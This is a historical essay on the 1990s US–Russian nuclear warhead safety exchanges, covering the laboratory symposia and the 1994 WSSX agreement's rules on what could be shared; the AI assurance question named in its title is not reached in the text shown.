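# US–Russian nuclear warhead safety exchanges of the 1990s and what they imply for sharing military AI assurance methods

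## What were the warhead safety exchanges, and why did two nuclear rivals hold them?

The warhead safety exchanges were meetings, joint studies and technical contracts between American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. From the early 1990s to the mid-2000s, the laboratories helped each other keep nuclear warheads from going off by accident or falling into the wrong hands. The main legal basis was the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement (WSSX), which the two governments signed on 16 December 1994. It entered into force on 1 June 1995 and lapsed in 2005, after one renewal in 2000. Specialists discussed fire, lightning, ageing explosives, unreliable staff and what to do after an accident. They did not trade weapon designs, and the agreement excluded classified information.

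Throughout the exchanges, each country kept thousands of nuclear warheads for use against the other. The first reason to help a rival look after its warheads is that they can be dangerous even when nobody intends to fire them.

### Accidents, theft and the difference between them

At the center of a warhead is a plutonium core, which American engineers call the pit, inside a shell of chemical high explosive. To cause a nuclear explosion, the shell must detonate in a precise pattern that squeezes the pit evenly. An accident is very unlikely to reproduce that pattern, but a crash, a fire or a bullet can set off the explosive at one point, and lightning can send stray current through the weapon. American weapons therefore have to meet numerical limits. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a Department of Defense handbook, sets out these limits. The chance of a nuclear detonation in any credible accident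 must not exceed one in a million. If the explosive does go off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must also not exceed one in a million, a standard known as one-point safety. In the more likely kind of accident, the explosive burns or detonates and scatters plutonium over the surroundings, with no nuclear yield.

Warheads also deteriorate in storage. Heat and damp age the explosive and can make it more sensitive. Connor's newspaper report on dismantlement, *A crack that heralded catastrophe*, relayed an account by Oleg Bukharin, a Princeton specialist on Soviet weapons, of a vault in Ukraine where warheads allegedly stood too close together and the temperature rose by a couple of degrees. Transport adds the risk of collisions and of attack outside the secured site.

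Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos, the oldest American weapons laboratory, from 1986 and became the main chronicler of the exchanges, writes in *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* that the most dangerous stage is taking the weapon apart. After decades of corrosion, radiation damage and leaking gases, a warhead no longer quite matches its drawings. Dismantlement went wrong even in the United States, the richer and calmer of the two countries. In November 1992 workers at Pantex, the assembly plant in Texas, were running hot water over the explosive of a W48 artillery warhead to soften the glue when they heard a pop. The steel skin of the pit had cracked. They turned off the water and left the cell, and Connor reported that specialists needed two more months to make the weapon safe. A two-millimeter flaw in a weld had caused the crack. The Office of Technology Assessment's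 *Warhead Dismantlement Programs and Plans*, part of a 1993 study for Congress, recorded only minor contamination, but the plant stopped work on that warhead type until it had new procedures.

All of these are problems of safety, which for warheads means preventing accidental detonation or the accidental release of nuclear material. Security means preventing theft, tampering and unauthorized use. It differs from safety because a thief, unlike lightning, looks for weak spots in a design. The American laboratories call the two together "surety", and the Defense Department's definition of that term also includes positive control of the weapon. Some measures serve both purposes. Bukharin described a Soviet rule that two or three people carry out every operation on a weapon, with one reading the instructions aloud and checking the others' work. This catches mistakes and also hinders a dishonest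 technician, but it works only as long as the state can find and keep enough reliable people.

### The situation in 1991 and 1992

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup, confining the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to a compound in Crimea and taking the unit he could use to authorize a nuclear launch. The coup failed within days, but the Soviet Union dissolved by the end of December. In November, a group at Harvard had estimated that there were 27,000 nuclear weapons on Soviet territory. *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017) lists those outside Russia when the Union dissolved: some 1,240 warheads on long-range missiles and about 2,600 tactical (short-range) weapons in Ukraine, 1,040 missile warheads in Kazakhstan, and over 1,000 tactical weapons in Belarus.

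The tactical weapons were the first to return to Russia. Belarus announced in April 1992 that its tactical weapons were gone, and the Russian military said the same of Ukraine's on 5 May, almost two months ahead of the deadline. Within months of the Soviet Union's collapse, thousands of warheads had crossed new international borders, mostly by rail. They joined others already waiting to be dismantled. In October 1991, Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister who soon afterwards took charge of the whole Russian nuclear complex, had told American officials that his country might destroy 15,000 warheads over seven to nine years and would need $2 billion for storage buildings alone.

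The people who were to do this work were barely earning a living. When the American secretary of state, James Baker, visited the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk in the Urals in February 1992, its managers said the top salary was about 1,500 rubles a month, then less than $15. The Los Angeles Times' *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid* described some scientists as scraping for money to feed their families. Baker feared that Libya or Iran would hire them. The laboratory's deputy director answered that nobody had left and that, as far as he knew, nobody had received an offer. He suspected that American talk of a "brain drain" was putting the idea into people's heads. He seems to have been right about his colleagues. Hecker said in an interview with Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, that the exodus never happened.

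### Three pairs of laboratories

The United States and Russia divided responsibility for warheads in similar ways. In the United States, the Department of Energy owns the laboratories and plants that design, build and dismantle warheads, and the Department of Defense holds the finished weapons. In Russia, the Ministry of Atomic Energy, or Minatom, was responsible for design, production and dismantlement, and the Ministry of Defense held the finished weapons, which its 12th Main Directorate stored and moved. President Boris Yeltsin created Minatom from its Soviet predecessor in January 1992, and it became Rosatom in 2004.

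On each side, two physics laboratories designed the nuclear explosive, and an engineering laboratory worked on the parts around it, such as firing systems and safety devices. The Russian laboratories were the All-Russian Research Institutes of Experimental Physics (VNIIEF), Technical Physics (VNIITF) and Automatics (VNIIA). Sarov and Snezhinsk were closed cities, left off Soviet maps. Each American laboratory had a natural Russian counterpart, and under the 1994 agreement each pair led one area of work. Paul White of Los Alamos described this division of work in Hecker's *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, a collection of participants' recollections.

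| American laboratory | Russian counterpart | Area the pair led |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | VNIIEF, Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16) | Safety and security during dismantlement |
| Lawrence Livermore, California | VNIITF, Snezhinsk (formerly Chelyabinsk-70) | Handling sensitive information; emergency response |
| Sandia, New Mexico | VNIIA, Moscow | Protecting warheads from outside, in storage and transport |

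### A joint test and an exchange of visits

American and Soviet weapons specialists had spent their careers working against each other, and most had never met before the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it because they disagreed about how to check the size of an explosion. To settle this, each country set off a device at its own test site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September, while specialists from the other country measured the yield on site. The treaty entered into force in December 1990.

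Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the procedures mattered less than getting to know the American physicists, according to *Joint Verification Experiment*, an archive page from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The experiment also held a technical lesson. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of VNIITF, recalled in Hecker's roundtable that the Soviet side worried that the measuring cables might pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed something sensitive. It was hard even to state the worry without disclosing the secret. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the yield measurement did not need.

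Hecker wanted to go further, but for some time he could not win support in Washington. Fear of brain drain in the second half of 1991 persuaded the administration of George H. W. Bush. The directors of VNIIEF and VNIITF, Vladimir Belugin and Vladimir Nechai, visited Livermore and Los Alamos in February 1992. About two weeks later, Hecker and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, flew to Sarov and Snezhinsk. Sandia's director declined his invitation because it had arrived late and the laboratory judged the political risk too high.

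In Snezhinsk, the hosts and visitors drew up a long list of things to work on together, including the safety of arsenals, security during dismantlement, emergency response and the prevention of unauthorized use. In *A visit to Russia's secret nuclear labs*, Hecker reports hearing that National Security Council staff declared the document nonexistent and threw it in the waste basket. The energy secretary permitted only fundamental science. The laboratories therefore began with physics experiments and computer modeling, and work on warheads came later. These projects were called lab-to-lab programs because the laboratories arranged them directly with each other, with government permission but at first without a formal agreement.

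### Nunn–Lugar: equipment first

Help with the warheads themselves started through a different channel. On 12 December 1991 Bush signed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that set aside $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Congress authorized another $400 million the following year. The Nunn–Lugar program, later renamed Cooperative Threat Reduction, mostly bought American equipment and shipped it.

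The United States supplied armored blankets made of Kevlar, the fiber in bulletproof vests, to wrap around warheads and their containers in transit. In May 1992 Sandia staff showed a Russian delegation a blanket that had stopped a bullet, as pictured in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*. By the middle of June 1993, according to Budjeryn and colleagues, the United States had delivered 2,520 blankets. Under another agreement, it promised $20 million for kits to make up to 100 cargo railcars and 15 guard cars more secure. The aid also included accident-response gear, containers for nuclear material and design work for a storage building. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Opportunities to Aid Russian Dismantlement* found that by the end of March 1993 the Pentagon had proposed about $460 million of projects but committed only $31 million.

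All of this aid concerned what surrounded the warhead or the material removed from it. Russia did not ask for help with dismantlement and opposed American involvement in it. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed this to fear of exposing secrets and confidence in Russian skill. Yet in December 1992, during a visit to Los Alamos about the storage building, Rady Ilkaev, the deputy scientific director of VNIIEF, proposed direct, unclassified consultations on warhead safety. Russia did not want Americans handling its weapons, but its specialists wanted to discuss safety with people who had faced the same problems. The aid program, which shipped equipment from a donor to a recipient, offered little opportunity for such discussions. They took place instead at four symposia in 1993–94 and then under the warhead exchange agreement.

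### What each side wanted

Ilkaev traced the exchanges back to Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in April 1986. He told Hecker's roundtable that after the disaster, most Russian weapons specialists came to believe that safety required technology to reduce the influence of human error, as well as rules and discipline. "The US side was ahead of us in the technical means of safety," he said. Russian weapons scientists also told Hecker that Chernobyl happened because Soviet reactor engineers were isolated and could not learn from foreign colleagues. They insisted that bombs had always received stricter care than reactors, but they did not want to risk a similar accident by staying isolated themselves.

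Security had become a worry as well. Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF spoke of the "insider" terrorist, a threat she called unthinkable in Soviet times. Money was also a motive. Yuri Barmakov, then director of VNIIA, said his institute was driven at first by curiosity and "materialistic interest", while Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF denied that economics was the main driver. These recollections date from two decades later, and scientists may prefer to remember their scientific motives. Given how low salaries were in 1992, Barmakov's account is easier to believe. But money alone does not explain Ilkaev's proposal, since he asked for talks and Nunn–Lugar already offered far larger sums.

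American motives were more defensive. Washington feared that warheads and nuclear material would be stolen and that experts would emigrate. Hecker told Phippen he had been almost certain there would be an accident with so many weapons coming back for disassembly. In March 1996, a directive from President Bill Clinton added the longer-term aim of keeping the people responsible for both stockpiles competent, so that both countries could live with a ban on nuclear testing. The laboratories had their own reasons, including curiosity about how the other side did things.

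Officials in both countries disagreed about whether to cooperate. In November 1991 the Soviet Defense Ministry's chief engineer for nuclear weapons security doubted that his country needed American help at all, and members of the Russian parliament later complained that the aid diminished Russia as a nuclear power. David Nokes of Sandia recalled that many American officials still regarded Russia as the enemy. Support for cooperation came largely from the weapons scientists and, in Russia, also from their ministry, Minatom. Lev Ryabev, a senior Minatom official, held that both sides had to benefit from the work because one-sided gains would create suspicion.

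### Timeline, 1988–2005

Most of these dates come from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Timeline*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August–September 1988 | American and Soviet specialists measure each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment |
| 19 August 1991 | Coup attempt in Moscow |
| 12 December 1991 | Bush signs the Nunn–Lugar law |
| 25 December 1991 | Gorbachev resigns as the Soviet Union dissolves |
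| February 1992 | Directors of the American and Russian physics laboratories exchange visits |
| June 1992 | Bush and Yeltsin conclude the umbrella agreement for Nunn–Lugar aid |
| December 1992 | Ilkaev proposes consultations on warhead safety |
| Autumn 1993 – March 1994 | The laboratories hold four symposia on safety and security |
| 16 December 1994 | The two governments sign the warhead exchange agreement |
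| 1 June 1995 | The agreement enters into force |
| 21 March 1996 | Clinton issues the directive on stockpile cooperation with Russia |
| June 2000 | Specialists meet in Sarov for a workshop on dismantlement safety |
| 2000 | The governments renew the agreement for five years and add dismantlement to its scope |
| June 2005 | The agreement expires |

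## How did the two sides learn what they could discuss before there was an agreement?

Ilkaev made his December 1992 proposal on the sidelines of the visit about the storage building. His delegation, which also reviewed crash and fire tests of a pit container at Sandia, asked to meet American specialists in dismantlement. Paul White of Los Alamos told Hecker's roundtable that the Russians had said the work was going to plan, but that some issues might slow it down and a certain amount of cooperation could help. Ilkaev named several subjects for consultation and warned that the two sides would have to manage any cooperation carefully in such a sensitive area.

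White saw an unprecedented opportunity, but he thought the two governments had to take part, so he reported the conversation to Washington. No answer came. (One of the roundtable's questions puts this meeting in December 1993. That must be a slip, since the events that followed from it began early that year.)

The silence was probably due to a policy review rather than a refusal. Bill Clinton ordered the review of national security policy after becoming president in January 1993. According to Steve Andreasen, who worked on these issues at the National Security Council, it covered the fate of Soviet weapons in the successor states and the future of nuclear testing. White later said that it was laying the foundation for cooperation, but that the laboratory scientists did not know this at the time.

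### Talks about no weapon in particular

Early in 1993, without waiting for the review, Sandia started the Surety Technology Initiative. David Nokes led it, and Roger Hagengruber, a Sandia vice president, paid for it from internal funds. In April, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Symposia*, Nokes proposed to the Department of Energy a series of workshops for all six weapons laboratories. Participants would discuss the concepts, methods and engineering of safety and security, but nothing specific to a weapon. Both sides understood that the workshops were a stopgap until their governments agreed on something more formal.

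Such talks could still be useful, because many safety methods do not depend on the object they protect. To find out how likely a fire is to set off explosive inside a shipping container, an engineer lists the ways a fire could start, estimates how often each occurs, and calculates how hot the contents would get. The steps are the same for a warhead and for a crate of mining explosive. Two specialists can therefore compare their methods on an invented container, and each can put in the real figures at home. A local newspaper, the Tri-Valley Herald, included the remark "We'd love them to apply the talk to the weapons" in its report on one of the later meetings.

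Nokes recalled that nobody in Washington was willing to forbid the initiative and only a few people were willing to approve it. He named Victor Alessi at the Department of Energy and Anne Harrington at the State Department, which gave permission for joint seminars. At first the laboratories had no government money for the work, which Nokes called "nobody's day job", and coordination was poor.

### The July 1993 memoranda

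In July 1993 six Americans, five from the laboratories and one from the Department of Energy, traveled to Russia to find out whether the Russian laboratories wanted such workshops. They met first in Ekaterinburg, at an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences instead of a closed weapons site. About 30 Russians attended, most of them from VNIITF. White remembered that someone shouted "Colleagues!" as the visitors reached the top of the stairs. After three days the group went on to Moscow, where, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, they met more than a dozen people from VNIIEF, in a delegation led by Ilkaev and the minister, Mikhailov.

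The leading participants signed a memorandum with VNIITF on 8 July and another with VNIIEF on 14 July. In these, the laboratories agreed to hold symposia on six topics:

- risk analysis
- safety and security in transport
- hazardous materials
- the response of engineered systems to "abnormal environments", the American term for accident conditions such as fire or a crash
- human reliability, which concerns how often people make mistakes or break rules
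- the translation and communication of technical documents

The list names hazards and methods but no warheads or warhead components. Its last item is about the discussions themselves. Evgeny Avrorin of VNIITF recalled that the Ekaterinburg meeting also proposed a glossary. The specialists needed one because Russian uses a single word, *bezopasnost*, for both safety and security. An American and a Russian could agree on a sentence about *bezopasnost* while one meant protection against hazards such as lightning and the other meant protection against theft.

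Avrorin also remembered that VNIITF named separate coordinators for workshops on risk assessment and transport. By his account, the organizers planned to pay for the meetings through fees and research contracts between laboratories, and they also had a preliminary talk about handling explosives safely.

### A small budget

Nokes said that by the end of September 1993 the initiative had 40 projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in all, or an average of $12,500 each. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia, Eight Other Multiprogram Labs Under Scrutiny*, from February 1994, reported that Sandia had spent more than $900,000 to date on Russian projects of every kind, including work on reactor safety and environmental cleanup. By comparison, the same issue reported that the Defense Nuclear Agency was providing $26 million for the five Nunn–Lugar projects that Sandia managed.

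The projects were small enough that Sandia could pay for them without asking Congress for a new program. Hagengruber said he set up a $1 million account from the laboratory's weapons budget, and that Sandia spent at least 80 percent of it in Russia. He remembered doing this after touring the Russian laboratories in 1993, but Sandia Lab News places his visit to Snezhinsk late that year, when the 40 projects were already running. Either he misremembered the order of events or the first projects drew on other Sandia funds.

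Even small contracts mattered to the Russian side. Yuri Barmakov of VNIIA called them "a great help". Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF admitted that his colleagues disguised some lab-to-lab work as Nunn–Lugar projects because only Nunn–Lugar had a budget.

### The four symposia

The laboratories held four symposia in about six months. The subjects and most of the attendance figures below come from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The exact dates of the last three symposia come from two of the center's photo galleries, *Albuquerque and Sarov* and *Livermore/Pleasanton*.

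| Place and host | Date | Subject | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snezhinsk (VNIITF) | Early October 1993 | Risk assessment; describing abnormal environments | More than 170 experts from both countries |
| Albuquerque, New Mexico (Sandia) | 26 October – 2 November 1993 | Accident-resistant containers; transport | Nearly 60 Americans and 25 Russians |
| Sarov (VNIIEF) | 26 January – 2 February 1994 | Identifying, handling and managing hazardous materials | 23 Americans and their Russian hosts; 60 papers |
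| Pleasanton, California (Livermore) | 21–26 March 1994 | Safety of high explosives | Speakers included Boris Litvinov |

The sources disagree on several points. A photo caption from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies dates the Snezhinsk meeting to 29 September–4 October, while *Lab-to-Lab* gives 4–9 October. The later dates fit better with the center's description of five days of sessions in early October. The gallery for Albuquerque is dated 1994, but the joint memorandum from that meeting dates from November 1993. One caption calls the Sarov meeting the second symposium, and another correctly calls it the third. Nokes, speaking two decades later, placed the workshop on hazardous materials in Snezhinsk instead of Sarov.

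In Snezhinsk the specialists kept to general methods, but they seem to have learned there that more specific discussions would be useful. According to the center's account, which draws on White and Nokes, the discussion hinted at how much both sides could gain from topics that were "more sensitive, but still unclassified". The initiative's own rules kept the participants from discussing these topics. In Albuquerque they discussed safety and security issues related to weapons, but again stayed within what the center calls a "self-imposed boundary".

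The discussions moved closer to the warhead over time, whether or not anyone planned it. The laboratories began with ways of calculating risk, then discussed the containers and vehicles that carry dangerous cargo, and finally high explosives. Even then, they discussed explosives in general, not the charge in any particular weapon.

The specialists also got to know each other outside the sessions. In Sarov, White and Nokes met Yuli Khariton, who had led the design of the first Soviet atomic bomb, and the Russians beat the Americans at volleyball. White thought trust came from repeated encounters like these.

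VNIIA, Sandia's natural counterpart, joined the group late. After the Sarov symposium the Americans visited it in Moscow, and on 10 February 1994 officials of the Department of Energy and Minatom signed a protocol there. The protocol listed subjects that were safe to discuss: medical technology, industrial explosives, nuclear material accounting and commercial uses of detection equipment. Even the next meeting was "subject to approval by both sides' governments".

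### From a Russian draft to a signature

The two sides first discussed a formal agreement in August 1993, when Ilkaev came to Albuquerque. The American participants had talking points from their government, and Ilkaev had already consulted Russian officials. By then, White said, the Clinton administration had authorized preliminary talks for October, right after the Snezhinsk symposium. The Russians presented a draft at those talks. Lev Ryabev of Minatom said his ministry wrote the details under the general direction of the Foreign Ministry and then sent the text to the government.

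Formal negotiations began in February 1994. After two more short rounds in the spring and early summer, the negotiators initialed a final text. Hazel O'Leary, the American energy secretary, and Mikhailov signed it in Moscow on 16 December. The negotiations took only about five months, and the governments took roughly as long again to sign the initialed text.

The laboratories kept working in the meantime. Sandia Lab News (1994) reported that eight Russian scientists joined British and American colleagues from 21 April to 27 May for X-ray experiments on Saturn, a large pulsed-power machine at Sandia. From 29 August to 16 September, nine Russian weapons experts trained at Los Alamos on a mobile X-ray system for examining objects in a nuclear emergency, according to *Russian/US nuclear weapons labs share NDT technologies for emergency response*. In October, VNIIA sent the Americans a package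 of project proposals. Barmakov put the number at 54, and his colleague Andrey Sviridov put it at 56.

### Did the symposia win over the security officials?

Voznyuk told Hecker's roundtable that the workshops let "our security people" see that scientists could talk without breaking the rules, and that this led to the agreement. White made the milder claim that the symposia helped both governments gain confidence in the laboratories' experts.

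The symposia cannot explain why the governments decided to explore an agreement, though the July meetings may have contributed to that decision. Washington had authorized preliminary talks, and Ilkaev had sounded out officials in Moscow, before the first symposium opened. The Russians also produced their draft so soon after the Snezhinsk meeting that they must have either started it earlier or written it in great haste. The symposia could have influenced the negotiations, since three of the four took place before or around the time formal negotiations opened, and the last ended before the final rounds. White credited the speed of the negotiations to the trust the scientists had already built. That is plausible, although it surely also helped that Russia had asked for the talks and written the first draft.

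Other participants remembered the Russian side differently. Ryabev said that convincing his government was "not a major problem", because Mikhailov and the institutes' scientists knew where the boundaries were. Vladimir Rogachev of VNIIEF recalled resistance inside Russia, including from some agencies. Both may be right, since Ryabev belonged to the ministry that wanted the agreement and drafted it, whereas Rogachev moved into international work only in 1996 and may have been thinking of disputes over carrying out the agreement.

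Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF supports Voznyuk's general point. She said that early contacts assured the Russians, to a certain extent, that sensitive information would not leak and that neither side had a critical advantage in its designs. But she was referring to joint physics experiments with Los Alamos and work on protecting nuclear material ("high-energy-density physics and fences"). In Los Alamos Science (1996), John Shaner of Los Alamos recalled that shock-wave specialists on both sides had already come to know each other in the 1960s through their published papers. With the Joint Verification Experiment and the container project as well, Russian security officials had several years of evidence besides the symposia.

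The evidence of what security officials thought of the symposia is secondhand. The roundtable's 22 contributors came from the laboratories, the ministries and the White House staff, and none appears in it as a security official. The symposia were also an easy test of whether scientists would respect limits on discussion. The organizers had kept the permitted topics far from anything secret, so an official watching in Snezhinsk could learn that scientists kept to an agreed list, but not whether they would stop when answering a good technical question meant going just beyond what was allowed. Still, an official who suspected that weapons scientists would talk too freely had little evidence to judge by until large numbers of them had met. The symposia probably did more to speed up the negotiations than to bring them about.

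## What did the 1994 agreement let across, and what did it keep out?

The warhead exchange agreement that O'Leary and Mikhailov signed in Moscow is a few pages long, with eight articles and an annex. It covers technical information about keeping warheads safe and secure. The two governments agreed on which subjects their specialists could discuss and what the recipient of information could do with it. They did not promise to disclose any particular fact, so an engineer from either country could decline to answer a question without breaching the agreement. They also promised each other no money or equipment, and each was to pay its own expenses unless they agreed otherwise in writing.

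### The three subject areas

Article 3 begins with the subject Ilkaev had raised in December 1992, the safety and security of warheads and their materials during dismantlement. It does not limit which parts of the warhead may be discussed, and it could hardly do so, since people who take a warhead apart have to deal with everything in it. The general ban on classified information was therefore the main protection for secrets in this area. Specialists made little use of this provision at first. Paul White of Los Alamos told Hecker's roundtable that the laboratories held only one workshop on dismantlement safety, in June 2000, and he thought this might be because the topic was sensitive.

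The 1994 agreement already covered how to dismantle warheads safely and securely, but the governments "added" dismantlement when they renewed it in 2000. The addition, which White called deliberately ambiguous, opened the way to studying how one country could show the other that it was really dismantling its warheads.

The next area is the safety, security and physical protection of warheads and their components, which the negotiators limited to work done "through external means". An engineer can protect a warhead from bullets by redesigning it or by putting something bulletproof around it, and only the redesign requires knowing how the warhead works. In *On International Cooperation in Nuclear Weapons Safety*, Afanasiev lists VNIIEF projects that show how much specialists can do from outside. The institute developed a protective sheet and tested it against bullets, drills, an oxygen torch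 and an electric arc cutter. The sheet can line a truck, a rail car, a storage building or even an ordinary safe.

Another VNIIEF design was a dome of separate blocks, which a crew could carry to an accident and assemble over a damaged warhead. It holds in an explosion equivalent to as much as 100 kilograms of TNT. To use it, the crew needs to know that the warhead contains less explosive than that, but not how much it contains or in what shape. An upper limit can often stand in for a secret figure in this way, and this probably explains why protection from outside was the easiest area to work in. (Afanasiev's list covers work under the warhead exchange agreement and under others, and he does not always separate them.)

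### Why rivals would agree on what to publish

The last area in Article 3 looks out of place in an agreement about accidents and theft. It covers the technical assessment of already public information on warhead design ("open materials") and the drafting of recommended criteria for what the two countries should publish about warheads.

Two nuclear rivals have a good reason to work together on deciding what to keep secret. The physics of a warhead is the same in both countries, so each can give away facts that the other is still guarding. An American agency could declassify a principle of warhead design that Russia had kept secret for forty years. The disclosure would teach the weapons designers in Sarov very little, but it could save years of work for a country trying to build its first bomb, and neither Moscow nor Washington wanted that. In the agreement's preamble, both governments reaffirmed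 their commitment to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they had promised not to help countries without nuclear weapons get them.

Yuri Barmakov of VNIIA remembered being pleasantly amazed that the Americans put as much emphasis as his own institute on keeping nuclear weapons information from spreading. Sandia later hired VNIIEF employees to investigate what signs would show outsiders that a third party was developing and testing nuclear weapons. Under a contract with the Pentagon, VNIIEF also wrote a history of Soviet nuclear weapons and a book on the safety of Russian ones. Shared criteria would help in deciding what to leave out of such books.

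Assessing published material could itself reveal secrets. An American expert who told a Russian that a published sketch of a warhead was wrong would reveal something about American warheads. Commenting on nine sketches and declining to comment on the tenth might reveal more. General criteria reduce this risk, because experts can agree that a whole kind of information should stay out of print without judging any one example. But the article also provides for assessing the open materials themselves, so the experts could not avoid the problem altogether. The criteria were also only recommendations, so each government could still publish what it liked.

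### The three working groups

The agreement allowed for working groups on the topics in Article 3, and the laboratories set up three, each co-chaired by an American and a Russian from the paired laboratories. Los Alamos and VNIIEF led the group on dismantlement. German Smirnov, VNIIA's chief designer, and John Kane of Sandia chaired the group on protection through external means. Smirnov told Hecker's roundtable that this group made progress more easily because it handled the least sensitive issues, storage and transport.

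Smirnov also credited his group with the delivery of rail cars, protective gear and tools for emergency teams. Much equipment of this kind came through the Nunn–Lugar program, so he may have confused that program's work with his group's. Barmakov said people at VNIIA never sorted their work by agreement and thought of it all as dealings with the American laboratories.

Livermore and VNIITF led the remaining group, on handling sensitive information and on emergency response. Sensitive information is clearly linked to the article on publication. Article 3 does not mention emergency response, although the preamble mentions the severe consequences of an accident. Officials must have treated it as part of one of the listed areas, most likely protection through external means. In June 1997 Roger Ide of Livermore organized a workshop in Sarov on responding to nuclear weapon accidents. The participants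 discussed how each country organizes its response and how to assess the damage, predict and limit the consequences, train people, and handle damaged weapons safely.

### Following a document through Article 6

Article 6 contains the rules on information. Suppose, for example, Livermore wants to send VNIITF a paper on approaching a warhead after a truck fire.

Livermore first has to make sure the paper contains nothing classified, since Article 6 allows only unclassified technical information. It applies American law, because Article 7 makes each country's participation subject to its own legislation. The main American statute is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes weapon design information secret, and the agreement creates no exception to it.

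The paper also has to stay within the permitted subjects. The US Department of Energy divides the care of a nuclear stockpile into safety, security, reliability and performance. GAO's *International Cooperation on Nuclear Weapons*, a letter from Congress's auditors, described scientific and technical projects with Russia as limited to safety and security. Advice on making a warhead more likely to explode as intended was therefore not allowed, even if it was unclassified. This line is less clear in practice, because measurements of how an explosive ages help to show both whether it has become dangerous to handle and whether it would still work.

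American officials set similar limits on a wider program of stockpile cooperation, which they meant to begin after a nuclear test ban was signed. Their draft *Ground Rules for U.S.-Russian Scientific and Technical Cooperation* (1995) kept all discussion unclassified and restricted activities that directly applied to weapon design or to better military performance. Classified discussion would have required a new decision by the US government.

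Once the paper has passed these checks, Livermore has to follow the transmission procedures. The Steering Committee, the joint body in charge of the exchange, was to write guidelines for them. Each country's representatives on the committee controlled what passed between the two countries.

Livermore then decides whether the paper is sensitive. The agreement uses this word for unclassified information that the two sides want to keep from anyone outside the exchange. The sender makes the decision under its own laws and has to mark the document clearly. If Livermore marks the paper sensitive, VNIITF has to treat it that way, even when a similar Russian paper would be freely available.

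After the paper arrives, Russian law governs how VNIITF stores and handles it. This was probably the only workable arrangement, because neither country would have let the other's law apply inside its weapons laboratories. But it makes the paper's protection depend on the recipient's law. If Russian law had no penalty for leaking a foreign laboratory's unclassified paper, an American marking would not create one.

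Only the number of people required for the exchange and its associated programs may read the paper. VNIITF may not give it to a third party unconnected to the agreement without the American side's express consent. This restriction would apply even to the British, whose scientists had worked with both Russians and Americans at Sandia in the spring of 1994.

Finally, VNIITF may use the paper only for the purposes of the agreement, which are the safety and security of warheads and their materials. This rule was important because the named participants included the Russian Ministry of Defense and the American Department of Defense, which ran the armed forces that would fight each other in a war. A description of how a guarded rail car resists attack helps a ministry protect its own trains, but it would also help anyone planning to raid the other country's trains. No clause barred intelligence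 officers from reading such a description, but they were allowed to use it only for safety and security.

### Consensus, damage claims and the five-year term

The Steering Committee had members from the US Departments of Energy and Defense, Minatom and the Russian Ministry of Defense. It approved the program of exchanges, and a Coordinating Group below it prepared the proposals. Both had to decide by consensus, so on paper any member could block a project. The Russian Ministry of Defense, for example, could stop one that Minatom and both American departments wanted. The two countries' foreign ministries and security services had no seats, but they could still act through their own countries' laws.

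For joint studies and experiments, the Department of Energy and Minatom had to ratify a further document containing detailed guidelines. Meetings to present papers were therefore simpler to arrange than experiments.

Under Article 7, a government that received technical information also could not claim damages from the other side's organizations or staff if using that information harmed its own property or personnel. Safety advice is risky to give. An American might recommend a way of loosening old explosive that works well on American explosive but sets off a slightly different Russian one. Without the bar on claims, a cautious laboratory lawyer would have told the specialists not to recommend anything.

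The protection covers harm from information, but not from a faulty container or an accident during a joint experiment. It stops claims by the receiving government but does not mention claims by people living near a plant. These gaps mattered little while the specialists mainly exchanged papers, and became more important as the laboratories took on contracts and hardware. Liability later became one of the disputes around the agreement's lapse.

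The agreement was to last five years and would then end unless the two governments, after a joint review, agreed in writing to extend it for five more. Either could leave at any time with six months' written notice. The duty to protect sensitive information was meant to continue after the agreement ended, because each country would still know what it had learned from the other.

Article 8 preserves the duty to protect sensitive information if the agreement "is terminated", but does not mention expiration. The annex on intellectual property is drafted more carefully and preserves its own rights and duties after "termination or expiration". Because the agreement expired without being terminated, a lawyer could argue that after 2005 each country was free to publish the other's papers marked sensitive. This argument goes against the evident intention, and the Russian text, which is equally authentic,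 may leave less room for it.

The annex begins with the assumption that the work would produce no significant intellectual property apart from copyrights, but Afanasiev counts twelve Russian patents for VNIIEF's seals alone and four for the dome.

### Three classes of information

Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF, who worked with the agreement, told Hecker's roundtable that there were three categories of information: what the two sides could never exchange, what only American and Russian specialists could exchange, and what could circulate freely worldwide. Graded sharing here means sorting information this way, with a different rule for who may receive each category. The alternative is to share everything or nothing, and nuclear rivals facing that choice nearly always share nothing.

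Vorontsova gave no examples. Those in the table are inferences from other participants' accounts.

| Class | Example | Governing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never exchanged | The design of a particular warhead's nuclear explosive | Article 6 admits only unclassified information, and each country's secrecy law still applies |
| Exchanged only between American and Russian specialists | How to dissolve explosive from warhead components | The sender marks it as sensitive. The recipient limits the readers, gets consent before passing it to a third party and uses it only for the agreed purposes |
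| Free to the world | VNIIEF's patented seals and protective sheet | Article 6 sets no limit on readers if the sender has not marked the information. The annex lets both governments distribute joint papers publicly |

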